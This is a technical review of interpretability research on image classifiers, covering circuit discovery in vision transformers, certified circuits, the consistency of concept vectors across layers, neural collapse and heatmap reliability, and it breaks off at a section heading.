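Human judges examined 300 links between a concrete thing and an abstract concept. Of the links on which a majority agreed, 74.6% had a specific relation, such as fire standing for anger, compared with 22.9% when the researchers paired the things with the wrong concepts. This shows that the names suit their concepts. A stricter control would use names of less important features from the same icon.

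Interventions provide stronger evidence. Adding noise to the circuit's most important features sharply reduced the probability of the right concept. At the highest noise level, disrupting features that carried 10% of the credit cut it to about a quarter. Adding noise to an equal number of random features outside the circuit had almost no effect. Because about 95% of features are inactive for any one icon, a comparison with equally active features would have been a stricter test.

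The circuits were not sufficient on their own. When Ding and colleagues kept only a circuit's features and disrupted all the others with noise, the class score was about as low as with a random circuit of the same size. Restoring the most active 3% of the features outside the circuit brought the score to 50% of its original value, and restoring 4% brought it to 98%. Restoring outside features did not help when the circuit was random.

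They describe the extra features as a small complement to a necessary backbone. But the transcoders have 589,824 features, so 4% is about 23,600 if the percentage refers to all features outside the circuit. That is more than 100 times the size of an average circuit and about four-fifths of the number of features active for a typical icon. The features in the circuit are necessary for the prediction, but the circuit leaves out most of what the network needs to make it.

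### The missing attention

An MLP works on one token at a time, so it cannot combine a wheel in one patch with a window in another until attention has brought the information together. These circuits are meant to explain the step from parts to a whole object, but that step depends on the attention blocks, which the circuits describe least.

The residual replacement model includes attention's effects in its gradients but does not show them separately. A link from "round fruit" to "Granny Smith" could mean that an MLP converted one into the other within a patch, or that attention carried the evidence from the apple's patches to the CLS token. The researchers leave interactions between the CLS token and the patches to future work.

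Cross-layer transcoders replace only the MLPs, so their global weights measure only what one feature adds to another through the residual stream of the same token. If a wheel feature affects the CLS token only through attention, the global weight does not include that effect. Gradients for a particular image can include it, but they do not explain why the CLS token attended to the wheel's patch.

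*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns in language models through pairs of features. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and both come from tokens that are approximately sums of features, so the score splits into one term for each pair of features. In a vision transformer, such a term might show that an "animal" feature in the CLS token makes it attend to a patch with an "ear" feature. Chatzoudis and colleagues name adding attention heads to their transcoder circuits as a next step.

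## Which internal connections a class needs

Circuits of sparse features mostly leave out attention. Another kind of circuit includes it, using whole attention heads and MLP blocks as its parts. The residual stream connects each part to every later one, and the circuit for a class is the set of these connections that the network needs to recognise the class. The circuit shows the route information takes, for example from a head in layer 3 to the MLP in layer 7, but not what the information represents, such as fur or wheels.

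Earlier automatic methods for vision looked for neurons or channels instead of connections. A method from 2019 extracted a subnetwork for each class, Hamblin and colleagues pruned AlexNet in 2022, and Rajaram and colleagues later used the strength of connections between units to trace concepts through the network. The search for connections began in language models with ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023.

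How good a circuit looks depends on whether it is defined by connections or by components. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used ACDC on five language models and tested the core of the resulting circuits in two ways. Accuracy was between 12% and 62% when they kept only the selected connections, and between 51% and 99% when they kept every outgoing connection of the same components. A list of important components can therefore seem nearly complete because it includes many connections that were not selected.

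### Cutting one connection at a time

Żukowska and colleagues adapted ACDC to vision transformers as Vi-CD (visual circuit discovery). ViT-B would have 32,491 connections if the query, key and value of every head counted as separate destinations. Vi-CD instead gives all the heads in a layer one shared input, which leaves 2,041 connections to test.

The method needs pairs of photographs that differ only in the object. For each class, the researchers took 128 photographs that the network classified correctly. The second version of each photograph, with the object painted out, came from a dataset called ForAug. The search then has three steps:

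1. It runs both versions through the network and records what every component adds to the residual stream.
2. It cuts one connection by giving the receiver what the sender produced for the painted-out version. The sender's other connections stay as they were. This is called activation patching.
3. If the class's logit changes by less than a set threshold, the cut becomes permanent. The search then tests the next connection in the reduced network.

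In an invented example, three connections lead directly to the "dog" logit, which is the sum of what they carry.

| Connection carries | Original photograph | Dog painted out |
|---|---|---|
| Ear | 3 | 0 |
| Fur | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | 2 | 2 |
| Logit | 6 | 2 |

Cutting only the ear connection lowers the logit from 6 to 3. Cutting only the fur connection lowers it from 6 to 5, and cutting only the grass connection doesn't change it. With a threshold of 1.5 on the drop in the logit, only the ear connection stays in the circuit, and the logit is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5.

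### Small circuits and what they leave out

Żukowska and colleagues tested the method on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and on a ViT-B trained on ImageNet's labels. In the ViT-B, circuits with about 200 connections, fewer than 10% of the total, reached near-perfect accuracy on their class. The best alternative, EAP-IG, needed about ten times as many for similar accuracy. EAP-IG estimates the effect of cutting each connection with integrated gradients, using the altered input as the baseline. A simpler variant that uses a single gradient did little better than cutting connections at random.

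Vi-CD finds smaller circuits partly because it tests each cut in a network that already includes the earlier cuts, while gradient methods score all connections once and keep the highest. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the highest-scoring connections may not form a working path. In the language models they tested, EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections as ACDC to preserve half of the accuracy. Vi-CD takes more computing time, however, because it has to test every connection at least once.

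The accuracy figure covers only photographs of the target class, so a circuit that answered "zebra" to every photograph would score 100% on zebras. To test whether circuits can also tell classes apart, the researchers merged the circuits of two classes and ran the result on photographs of both. The merged circuits could distinguish the two classes without further training, which a circuit with one fixed answer could not do. Distinguishing two classes is still much easier than choosing among 1,000.

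The painted-out photographs also limit what we can learn from a circuit. A cut connection still delivers the value it carried for the painted-out version. In the example, grass supplies 2 of the 6 units of the dog logit, and its connection carries the same value in both versions, so cutting it changes nothing. Vi-CD would remove it at any threshold, even if the network could not recognise the dog without the grass, and the circuit's score of 5 still includes those 2 units. The 90% of connections outside a class circuit therefore still supply the background, and the circuit's near-perfect accuracy may depend on it.

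Żukowska and colleagues present this as an advantage because it directs the search towards the object. That is reasonable for studying how the network processes the object. But if a circuit contains no background connections, that isn't evidence that the class doesn't rely on background. Finding those connections would require keeping the object and replacing its surroundings.

### Classes that share connections

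The researchers compared circuits by their Jaccard similarity, the IoU from Network Dissection applied to connections instead of pixels. In OpenCLIP, the circuits for two corgi breeds, the Pembroke and the Cardigan, overlapped much more with each other than with the circuits for a revolver or a tench (a fish). The revolver's circuit was most similar to those for "rifle" and "assault rifle" and had little in common with those for animals. The pattern also held when the researchers compared only the connections that appeared in every repeated search for a class, and the dog breeds formed a clear group.

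This suggests that the network uses some of the same components for different dog breeds, and some for different firearms, although neither "dog" nor "firearm" is a class. This is consistent with InceptionV1, where dog-head neurons are used for many breeds. But a shared connection may not carry the same information for both classes. It carries a vector of 768 numbers for every patch, and the same head could send evidence of short legs for one breed and of a long tail for another. Comparing the vectors would show whether the classes share a computation or only a connection.

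Vi-CD can also search for a circuit that separates two classes, using photographs of both. Most of the connections in these circuits also appeared in the circuits for each class alone. Żukowska and colleagues conclude that the classifier tells two classes apart by reusing the connections that it uses to recognise them. However, they counted a connection as belonging to a class if any of the repeated searches for that class had found it, which favours a high overlap.

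### Blocking a route

Blocking a real route in a circuit should change the network's behaviour predictably. The researchers tested this on typographic attacks, in which a word such as "orange" pasted onto a photograph makes CLIP name the word instead of the object. They treated the photograph with the word as the original and the one without it as the altered version, and searched for the connections that the attack needs. For each component in the circuit, they calculated the average difference that the word makes to its output. They then removed the part of the component's output that lay in the direction of that difference when classifying new images.

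With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%. The researchers had chosen the intervention's strength to cut the rate by about 90%, so the fall is less informative than the effect on accuracy for photographs without text, which dropped only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing attacks in which the word ran along the image's border reduced that accuracy more, from 57.1% to 49.9%. Steering an equal number of random connections suppressed the attack much less, so the circuits contain connections that matter specifically to the attack.

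A test with firearm circuits gave a weaker result. OpenCLIP had to match photographs to captions, some of which had danger-related words inserted, and it wrongly retrieved the altered captions for 11.7% of the photographs. Steering along the circuits for three firearms cut this rate to between 4.9% and 5.7%, but steering along random connections also cut it, to about 9%. About two-fifths of the improvement would therefore have come from disturbing any connections, whether or not they belonged to the firearm circuits.

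### Why repeated searches disagree

For each of ten classes, Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD 20 times, with a new sample of 128 photographs each time. Circuits for the same class had Jaccard similarities of 0.6 to 0.8. If two circuits have 200 connections each, a similarity of 0.6 means they share 150, and 0.8 means about 178. Two random sets of that size in ViT-B would share about 20. Vi-CD therefore finds much the same circuit each time, but between a tenth and a quarter of the connections differ from one run to another.

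The researchers attribute this to redundancy, meaning the network has several routes that can do the same job. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* why a search would miss some of these routes. They describe circuits as combinations of logic gates. In an AND gate, the receiver needs all its inputs, and in an OR gate, any one is enough. A search that removes whatever seems unnecessary will keep every input to an AND gate but only one input to an OR gate.

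The earlier car network in which either part is enough shows how the choice of photographs can decide which input survives:

car = 1 − ReLU(1 − wheel − window)

Suppose both parts drop to 0 in the painted-out version, the threshold is 0.05, and the search always tests the wheel first. If wheel and window are both 1, cutting the wheel leaves car at 1, so the search removes the wheel and has to keep the window. If the wheel is 1 but the window is only 0.9 in another sample, cutting the wheel lowers car to 0.9, so the search keeps the wheel and removes the window. The network is the same and the redundancy is real, but because of the threshold, a small difference between the photographs produces two circuits with no connection in common.

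Chen, Yang and colleagues propose running the search in both directions. The second search starts from the altered input and restores one connection at a time. In the car network, restoring either the wheel or the window brings car back to 1, so this search finds both. It would miss the inputs to an AND gate, because restoring one alone does nothing. A connection that only the first search finds belongs to an AND gate, and one that only the second finds belongs to an OR gate. Applying both searches to a vision transformer would show how much of the disagreement comes from alternative routes.

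The best evidence for redundancy comes from language models. Bayat Makou and colleagues had models continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the correct answer was D. They varied how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three circuits from the same kind of words. Yet a circuit found with one sample worked almost equally well on another, with 99% to 102% of its original accuracy. Connections that appeared for only one kind of word had zero accuracy by themselves, but when added to the shared core, they helped with other kinds of words nearly as much as with their own. Żukowska and colleagues do not report testing circuits from one sample of photographs on another, so redundancy is plausible but not established for vision.

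Some of their own results suggest that the disagreement is partly noise. Circuits became steadily more similar as the sample grew from 8 photographs to 128, so small samples cause some of it. The least stable connections started at attention heads, and most of the unstable connections in the language models also involved attention. But 34.5% of connections appeared in at least 90% of a class's searches, which suggests a stable core.

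Larger samples help because a connection's importance varies from input to input. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 Small by cutting connections, one input at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its average. Estimating the effects from gradients increased the variation, often to more than the average. Vi-CD makes real cuts, so it avoids the gradient noise but not the variation between photographs. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average similarity across at least 100 resampled datasets is above 0.8, which is the top of Vi-CD's range. Méloux and colleagues also warn that unstable results are consistent with redundancy but do not prove it.

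Better scoring can help too. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces CEAP, which changes how EAP-IG averages gradients. EAP-IG gives every step between the two inputs equal weight, whereas CEAP weights each gradient by how much the activation changes during that step. Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first of two steps and rises to 1 in the second, while its gradient is 4 in the first step and 0 in the second. EAP-IG gives it a score of (4 + 0) ÷ 2 = 2. CEAP gives it 4 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, which makes more sense because the activation changed only when the output no longer depended on it. When the data were resampled, the circuits found with CEAP overlapped with one another at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more, so some of the instability in earlier work came from the scoring method.

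Wu and colleagues also found differences between circuits that no scoring rule should remove. When they found a circuit for each sentence separately, sentences built on different templates used different circuits for the same grammatical task, and some groups of circuits hardly overlapped. Photographs of one class may also use different circuits, since a close-up of a corgi's face and a distant corgi on a beach offer different evidence. In the residual replacement model's circuits, photographs of the same class shared fewer features in early layers than in late ones, which supports this idea. A class circuit may therefore be a blend of several circuits that changes with the sample of photographs.

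### Guaranteed stability

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee against small changes to the set of photographs. Their method, which works with any existing search, starts with 50 photographs of a class and deletes each with a probability of 60%, leaving about 20. It runs the search on these and repeats the process 1,000 times with new random deletions. A component enters the circuit if more than 95% of the runs select it, and the method rules it out if more than 95% reject it. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the component out.

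The guarantee follows from the deletions. If someone swaps one photograph for another, the result can change only in runs that kept that photograph, which is 40% of them. A component with 95% of the votes will still have at least 55%, which is a majority. The general formula gives the number of photographs, r, that anyone can add, remove or replace:

r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p, rounded down

Here τ is the required share of votes and p is the probability of deletion. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the result is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. The method estimates the votes from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

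Anani and colleagues prove that a certified component keeps its majority of the votes after such edits. They describe the certified circuit as unchanged, but the method could still produce a different one. For example, a component with 96% of the votes could drop to 56% after one swap. Most runs would still select it, but a complete rerun of the method would abstain and leave it out.

The main experiments used the convolutional network ResNet-101 and 100 ImageNet classes. The components were channels, and the underlying search kept those most relevant to the class. To test a circuit, the researchers set all channels outside it to zero and measured accuracy on photographs labelled with the circuit's class. The table gives the best accuracy over all circuit sizes.

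| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings and poses) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside the 1,000 classes) | 81% | 93% | 98% |

On ImageNet, the certified circuits kept 34% of the channels, compared with 70% for the ordinary ones. A majority vote over the same 1,000 runs was more accurate than the ordinary circuits but less accurate than the certified ones, so the strict threshold improves accuracy beyond what averaging achieves.

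These accuracies do not measure faithfulness, however. A faithful circuit would behave like the full network, which gets 7% on ImageNet-A, but the circuits get 94%. Setting the other channels to zero removes much of the evidence for rival classes, so the circuit's own class wins more easily. The effect is clear in the last row, where no image shows an object from the 1,000 classes. Every "correct" answer there is a false detection, and the certified circuits made one 98% of the time. The ImageNet row is also weaker evidence because the researchers tested the circuits on the same photographs they had used to find them.

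The gains were also smaller in transformers. In ViT-B/16, where the components were the MLPs' output channels, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points in peak accuracy. Anani and colleagues certified connections only in GPT-2 Small. On the original kinds of prompt, those circuits matched the accuracy of EAP-IG's circuits with 38% to 75% fewer connections.

Nobody has yet certified the connections that Vi-CD finds, and doing so would take a lot of computation. For ResNet-101, the 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds per class instead of 1,007 seconds, because the researchers scored every photograph once and reused the scores. Vi-CD cannot reuse scores this way, since its decision about each connection depends on the cuts it has already made, so it would need 1,000 complete searches for each class.

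A stronger guarantee requires more photographs, because covering 59 changes means deleting about 99% of them in each run. Out of 50 photographs, that usually leaves none or one. With 1,000 photographs, circuits certified for 59 changes were more accurate than ordinary ones on all five test sets. Certified circuits also barely changed when the researchers repeated the procedure with different random deletions; their average similarity was 0.97. That figure is not comparable with Vi-CD's 0.6 to 0.8, because the photographs stayed the same across these repeats.

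The channels on which the method abstained often responded to things that merely accompany the class. For "digital watch", the certified channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the unstable ones responded to hands and wrists. The method tends to drop a channel for something that appears in only some of the photographs, because the channel's vote is inconsistent. But if almost every photograph of a crocodile showed water, a channel for water could pass the 95% test as easily as a channel for teeth.

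## Why middle-layer and final-layer explanations disagree

Explanations of one prediction usually involve different concepts at different layers, and often they do not conflict. In GoogLeNet, for example, the windows, cranes and water detected at mixed4d and the nearly complete fireboat detected at mixed5b are two stages of the same evidence. The conflicts that need explaining are about the same concept at different layers. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut et al., 2024) applied TCAV to a ResNet-50 and found that stripes counted towards "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but made no difference at earlier ones. Yet a linear classifier could detect stripes in every layer with more than 96% accuracy.

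Many explanations don't show this disagreement because they use only one layer. *CE-FAM* (2025) observes that most methods measure a concept's contribution just before the final weighted sum, where it affects the prediction directly, and so miss concepts in lower layers. Late layers also keep some simple concepts. In *FaCT* (2025), late layers had a concept for red surfaces as well as concepts for baby faces and ping-pong balls.

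Some conflicts between layers reflect how the network works, and others come from the method.

### Concepts that are present but unused

In the network where a car needs both parts, car = ReLU(wheel + window − 1) and logit = 2 × car. A photograph of a bicycle gives a wheel activation of 0.6 and a window activation of 0.2. The ReLU's input is 0.6 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.2, so the car unit and the logit are both 0. A probe, a linear classifier that detects a concept from a layer's activations, would still detect the wheel. A middle-layer explanation based on the probe would therefore list the wheel, but a final-layer explanation would not.

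In another photograph, the wheel is again 0.6 but the window is 0.9. The car unit is then 0.5 and the logit is 1, and removing the wheel lowers the logit to 0. The network can therefore use a concept in one image but not in another, even when the concept is equally strong in both.

*ICON decomposition* (2026) reviews earlier evidence from language models that detecting a concept in a model's activations does not mean the model relies on it. Probes detected concepts that were irrelevant to the task, and erasing a concept from the activations often left the predictions unchanged. The same caution applies to image classifiers. Chorna and colleagues train a concept classifier at every layer and average its predictions over the images of a class. The resulting chart shows in which layers each concept is present, but not whether the class score depends on it.

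*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that the tokens that affect a vision transformer's object count can differ from the tokens that encode it. The researchers trained probes to predict the count from single tokens, and separately swapped tokens between images to see whether the model's answer changed. In the middle layers, swapping object patches changed the answer, although probes could barely predict the count from them. In the final layer, probes predicted the count accurately from object patches, but swapping those patches did not change the answer.

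The final-layer result is unsurprising if the network reads its answer from the CLS token, since a patch can affect that token only through later attention. In the middle layers, a single patch may encode only that an object is present, and the count may not exist until attention combines several patches. A probe for the final answer would miss this earlier evidence.

Researchers can also conclude that a network uses a concept when it may not. Nicolson and colleagues generated Elements, a set of artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, to control which concepts occur together. When all combinations were equally common, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers for the class "striped triangles". When triangles were the only red shapes, "red" scored highly too.

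The network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. The researchers conclude that it probably did not use red, and that the "red" CAV had come to point partly towards "triangle". They may be right, but red was a reliable sign of a triangle in these images, so the network could have used red as extra evidence and still made no mistakes. Recolouring the triangles and measuring the change in the logit would be a better test.

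### One concept, two directions

A researcher who compares "striped" at two layers trains two separate CAVs, and nothing guarantees that they mean the same thing. Nicolson and colleagues define what it would take. Let f be the part of the network that turns the earlier layer's activations, a₁, into the later layer's activations, a₂. The earlier CAV, v₁, and the later one, v₂, are consistent if the following holds for every image:

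f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

In other words, adding the concept in the earlier layer must change the later layer exactly as adding it there would.

A single ReLU can prevent this. In the car network, let v₁ add 0.5 to the wheel value. If wheel and window both start at 1, the car unit rises from 1 to 1.5. If both start at 0.2, their sum stays below 1 and the car unit remains at 0. v₂ would have to be 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second, so no single v₂ works for both.

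For a continuous and differentiable f, Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistent vectors exist only if f has this form:

f(a) = Ma + g(a) + b

Here M is a fixed, non-zero matrix, b is a constant, and g is a periodic function that repeats after a step of v₁. Such a step changes the output by the same amount everywhere, because the linear part always adds Mv₁ and g returns to its starting value. For example, f(a) = 2a + sin(2πa) rises by 2 with every step of 1. The researchers think a network is unlikely to contain a periodic function whose period happens to match a CAV.

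This condition is stricter than necessary for TCAV, which measures the effect of a tiny step. For any one image, a tiny step along v₁ moves the later layer's activations in some direction, and a matching step in that direction has the same effect. But that direction can vary between images, while a CAV is the same for all of them.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured how far real CAVs are from consistency, defining the error as the length of the difference between the two sides of the definition. For "striped" near the end of a ResNet-50, ordinary CAVs had a smaller error than random ones, so the two layers' directions have something in common. They then searched directly for the later vector with the smallest error, which lowered the error but not to zero. They suggest that CAVs in different layers represent different components of the same concept.

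The resulting TCAV scores can contradict each other. In one network trained on Elements, "cross" counted in favour of "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at the next, although classifiers detected shapes with over 93% accuracy at both. To find out how common this is, the researchers calculated a consistency score for each pair of concept and class:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers with a TCAV score above chance − 0.5)|

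Chance is the average TCAV score of random CAVs. With four layers, a concept-class pair gets a consistency score of 1 if all four agree, 0.5 if three do and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for 16 concepts and six classes in the ResNet-50. Layers usually agree on whether a concept helps a class. They split evenly on only 5.5% and 2.1% of pairs, although 23% and 14% of pairs scored 0.5 or less. The measure ignores distance from chance, so a concept whose TCAV score rose from 0.55 to 0.95 would count as perfectly consistent.

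*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation by calculating TCAV scores at many layers of three convolutional networks. At GoogLeNet's mixed4e layer, every concept tested for "zebra" scored highly, including "dotted". To remove such differences between layers, the method compresses each layer's CAV, aligns the compressed vectors and fuses them into one, which it then converts back into a direction for every layer. The table gives the average score for "zebra" across layers, with the standard deviation in brackets.

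| Network | Concept | Separate CAVs | Fused CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Striped | 0.78 (0.19) | 0.70 (0.04) |
| GoogLeNet | Zigzagged | 0.65 (0.23) | 0.50 (0.03) |
| GoogLeNet | Dotted | 0.46 (0.22) | 0.37 (0.02) |
| ResNet50V2 | Striped | 0.59 (0.07) | 0.60 (0.05) |
| ResNet50V2 | Zigzagged | 0.58 (0.05) | 0.60 (0.05) |
| MobileNetV2 | Striped | 0.60 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.02) |
| MobileNetV2 | Zigzagged | 0.62 (0.10) | 0.63 (0.03) |

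The fused scores vary much less across layers, but part of the training objective was to reduce that variance, so the smaller spread is no evidence that they are more accurate. Fusion would also erase a real difference between layers. He and colleagues count "zigzagged" as irrelevant to zebras, yet after fusion it still ties with "striped" in ResNet50V2 and scores slightly higher than "striped" in MobileNetV2.

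### What the last layer merges

Training on class labels does not reward a network for telling apart two kinds of object with the same label. A middle layer may separate them because they look different, while the last layer only has to give both a high score for the class.

The extreme case is neural collapse, which can appear when training continues after a network already classifies all its training images correctly. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists its four properties:

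- The last-layer activations of all images in a class shrink towards the class average.
- The class averages end up equally far from the overall average, with equal angles between them.
- Each class's weights in the final sum line up with that class's average.
- The network in effect chooses the class whose average is nearest.

After a complete collapse, a final-layer explanation could say which class an image resembles but not which kind of member it shows.

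Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, followed such a merger through a ResNet-50 trained on small greyscale pictures of clothing. They mapped the test images at 16 points in the network with t-SNE, which reduces activations to two dimensions while keeping near neighbours together. Up to layer 49 of 177, pictures labelled "bag" formed two widely separated groups. One contained purses with a handle that stood clear of the bag, and the other contained a mixture of clutches and satchels. The groups had connected by about layer 91 and seemed to have merged by layers 163 to 173. The network still classified 983 of 1,000 test bags correctly, so the merger did little harm to its accuracy on bags.

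A distinction may remain even when its groups merge on the map. Hoyt and Owen also lined up the bags along the direction in which they varied most. At the last of the 16 points, the two peaks of the distribution nearly touched, but the images at either end still showed different kinds of bag. The same method also distinguished flat from high-heeled sandals in the middle layers, where t-SNE had not shown two clear groups.

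Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, provide stronger evidence that distinctions can survive. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on those five labels. The last layer collapsed into five clusters, as the theory predicts. They then split each cluster in two without using the original labels, and trained a linear classifier to recognise the ten groups. It was over 93% accurate on the original ten classes, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten, when they matched groups to classes using the best of all possible assignments. The structure was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

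These results are compatible because the usual measure of collapse compares the spread within classes with the distance between them. Suppose that in the class "bag", purses sit at 10.0 along some direction and clutches at 10.1, while all other classes sit near 0. The spread within "bag" is tiny compared with the distance to the other classes, but a threshold at 10.05 separates purses from clutches perfectly. The last layer therefore still represents the distinction but makes almost no use of it. If the "bag" weight for this direction is 1, the difference between purses and clutches changes the "bag" logit by only 0.1.

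Airplanes and dogs, however, are easy to keep apart. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on broader categories of similar things, bicycles mixed with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, though buses and trains stayed apart from the bicycles. They also found the hidden structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG. Two kinds of bag resemble each other, as bicycles and motorcycles do, so whether a network keeps them apart may depend on its architecture and training. GoogLeNet did keep blue jays apart from other jays in layer mixed5b. So if a final-layer explanation omits a distinction, that is weak evidence that the layer has lost it.

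### Early evidence that reaches the output directly

An early block in a transformer can contribute to the class score directly through the residual stream, bypassing the middle blocks. Suppose the early blocks add 1.5 to the "dog" logit, one middle block adds 0.5 and the late blocks add 2, for a total of 4. An explanation of the middle block's own output covers only 0.5, while an explanation of the whole stream at that point covers 2, because the stream still includes the early blocks' 1.5. Two middle-layer explanations can therefore disagree with each other as well as with the final-layer explanation. ResNets also have skip connections, which add earlier activations to later ones, but GoogLeNet does not, so this cause does not apply to it.

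Researchers can follow the running total by applying the final class weights to an earlier state of the stream. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, write this as:

class scores at block b = E × x(b)

Applying the class weights E to x(b), a token's vector after block b, gives a ranking of the classes. The correct class then gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means first place. In all seven vision transformers tested, the average score rose from block to block for both patches and the CLS token. Attention made weaker contributions to the class across many tokens, starting in early blocks, while the MLPs made stronger ones near the end. In most models, the MLPs' influence peaked just before the last block. The last MLP can still change a patch, but no later attention layer can carry that change to the CLS token.

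*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the same readout on the CLS token to find the first layer at which the correct class ranks highest. The top-ranked class can change between a middle layer and the final layer, which makes the readouts at those layers disagree.

Training applies the class weights only to the final CLS token, so an earlier layer with a low readout may still hold the evidence in a direction that later blocks have yet to convert. Some information may also not have reached the CLS token yet. In the counting study, probes could already decode the count fairly well from the CLS token in the middle layers, but swapping that token between images did not change the answer. The researchers suggest that attention was still writing new signals into it.

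Vilas and colleagues compared their readout with linear probes trained at every layer of ViT-B/32. In inner layers, the probes often identified the class more accurately than the readout. But when the researchers removed patches one by one, the readout's ranking predicted which patches mattered, while the probes' scores did not. This comparison favours the readout because the researchers ranked patches by the readout's gradient, which estimates an effect, but by the probe's accuracy score, which measures only whether class information is present. Ranking patches by the readout's own class score would have been a fairer test.

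### Late heatmaps and the location of evidence

A middle-layer heatmap may highlight a wheel while a late-layer one highlights half the photograph. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives one reason: a Grad-CAM map has only as many cells as the layer it comes from. Software then enlarges the map to fit the photograph, which makes it smoother without adding detail. The last grid in GoogLeNet is 7 × 7, so each cell stands for a square 32 pixels wide.

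The wide receptive fields of late layers cause a more serious problem. A bright cell in a late-layer map shows where the network represented the evidence, which may not be where the evidence came from in the image. In a convolutional network, the two locations are usually close together.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which maps how regions of training images influence later predictions, compared maps from several layers of a ResNet. The maps highlighted the same object at every layer except the last convolutional one, where they focused less on the object and spread over more of the image. De Santis and colleagues likewise found that the map for "pews" in a photograph of a church was finer in earlier layers. However, the same networks recognised "car" poorly in earlier layers, so an earlier layer is not always better.

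In vision transformers, attention can carry evidence from one patch to any other. Vilas and colleagues used outlines of the labelled objects to separate object patches from background patches in ViT-B/32. In the last block, the correct class ranked first for 72% of object patches and 56% of background patches. A map of where the correct class ranked first would therefore highlight much of the background.

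Blocking all attention between patches reduced the share of all patches that ranked the correct class first from 61% to 0.12%, about what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. Removing the object patches from the input still left the correct class ranked first for 39% of the background patches, which then had no object to copy from. Some of the background's class information therefore comes from the object through attention and some from the background itself, and a late heatmap cannot separate the two.

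A sharper heatmap is not necessarily more faithful. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) introduces a heatmap method with a coarse single-layer version and a sharper version that combines layers. The single-layer version did better on deletion tests, which remove the highlighted pixels and measure how far the network's confidence falls.

### Unstable methods

Sometimes the explanation method causes the disagreement even though the layers agree. In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) trained a CAV for "tail" at a late layer of VGG16 and used it to retrieve photographs of two breeds of cat. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, changing only the random examples. The share of cat photographs retrieved ranged from 18% to 86% and averaged 52%. In ResNet-18, it ranged from 3% to 85%. A researcher who used one seed per layer could easily mistake a difference caused by the seeds for a concept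 fading between layers.

Their published procedure uses random arrays of numbers as the negative examples, whereas Kim and colleagues used random photographs, so the spread may be smaller in ordinary use. To reduce the spread, Soni and colleagues shift every example slightly towards its predicted class before training, and average ten classifiers. For VGG16, this raised the average to 81% and cut the standard deviation from 21 percentage points to 6. But the test counted every photograph of the two cat breeds, whether or not the tail was visible, so a CAV that had drifted from "tail" towards "cat" would also have done better.

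*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* shows mathematically that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random photographs. TCAV scores, however, often stop becoming more stable as N grows, because of the sign flips that *α-TCAV* smooths out. Averaging the scores of s separate runs is more reliable because it divides the variance by s. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 25 runs has a standard deviation of 0.02. The paper therefore recommends splitting a fixed supply of random photographs into many modest sets to get a stable score, and using one large set to get a stable direction.

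Averaging removes only the variation that the random photographs cause. All the runs use the same photographs of the concept, so any flaw in those remains. When He and colleagues altered the photographs of "dotted" until their activations at mixed5a resembled those of "striped", the TCAV score of "dotted" for "zebra" at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, although the network had not changed.

Heatmap methods also produce artefacts. *SVD-Fusion CAM* applies the random-weight test to several of them. After the weights were randomised and the network could no longer classify anything, the new maps had a correlation with the originals of 1.00 for Eigen-CAM, 0.92 for LayerCAM and 0.49 for XGrad-CAM. A difference between two layers' Eigen-CAM maps may therefore reflect only the structure of the image at each layer.

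Explanations can differ even between neighbouring layers. *CASE* (2025) examined two at the end of DenseNet-201, another convolutional network. Fewer than 20 channels were active per class in the last convolution, while nearly all channels were active in the normalisation layer. The maps from the convolution also differed more between classes. Two people who each chose "the last layer" could therefore publish different explanations of the same prediction.

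### How Visual-TCAV scores change across layers

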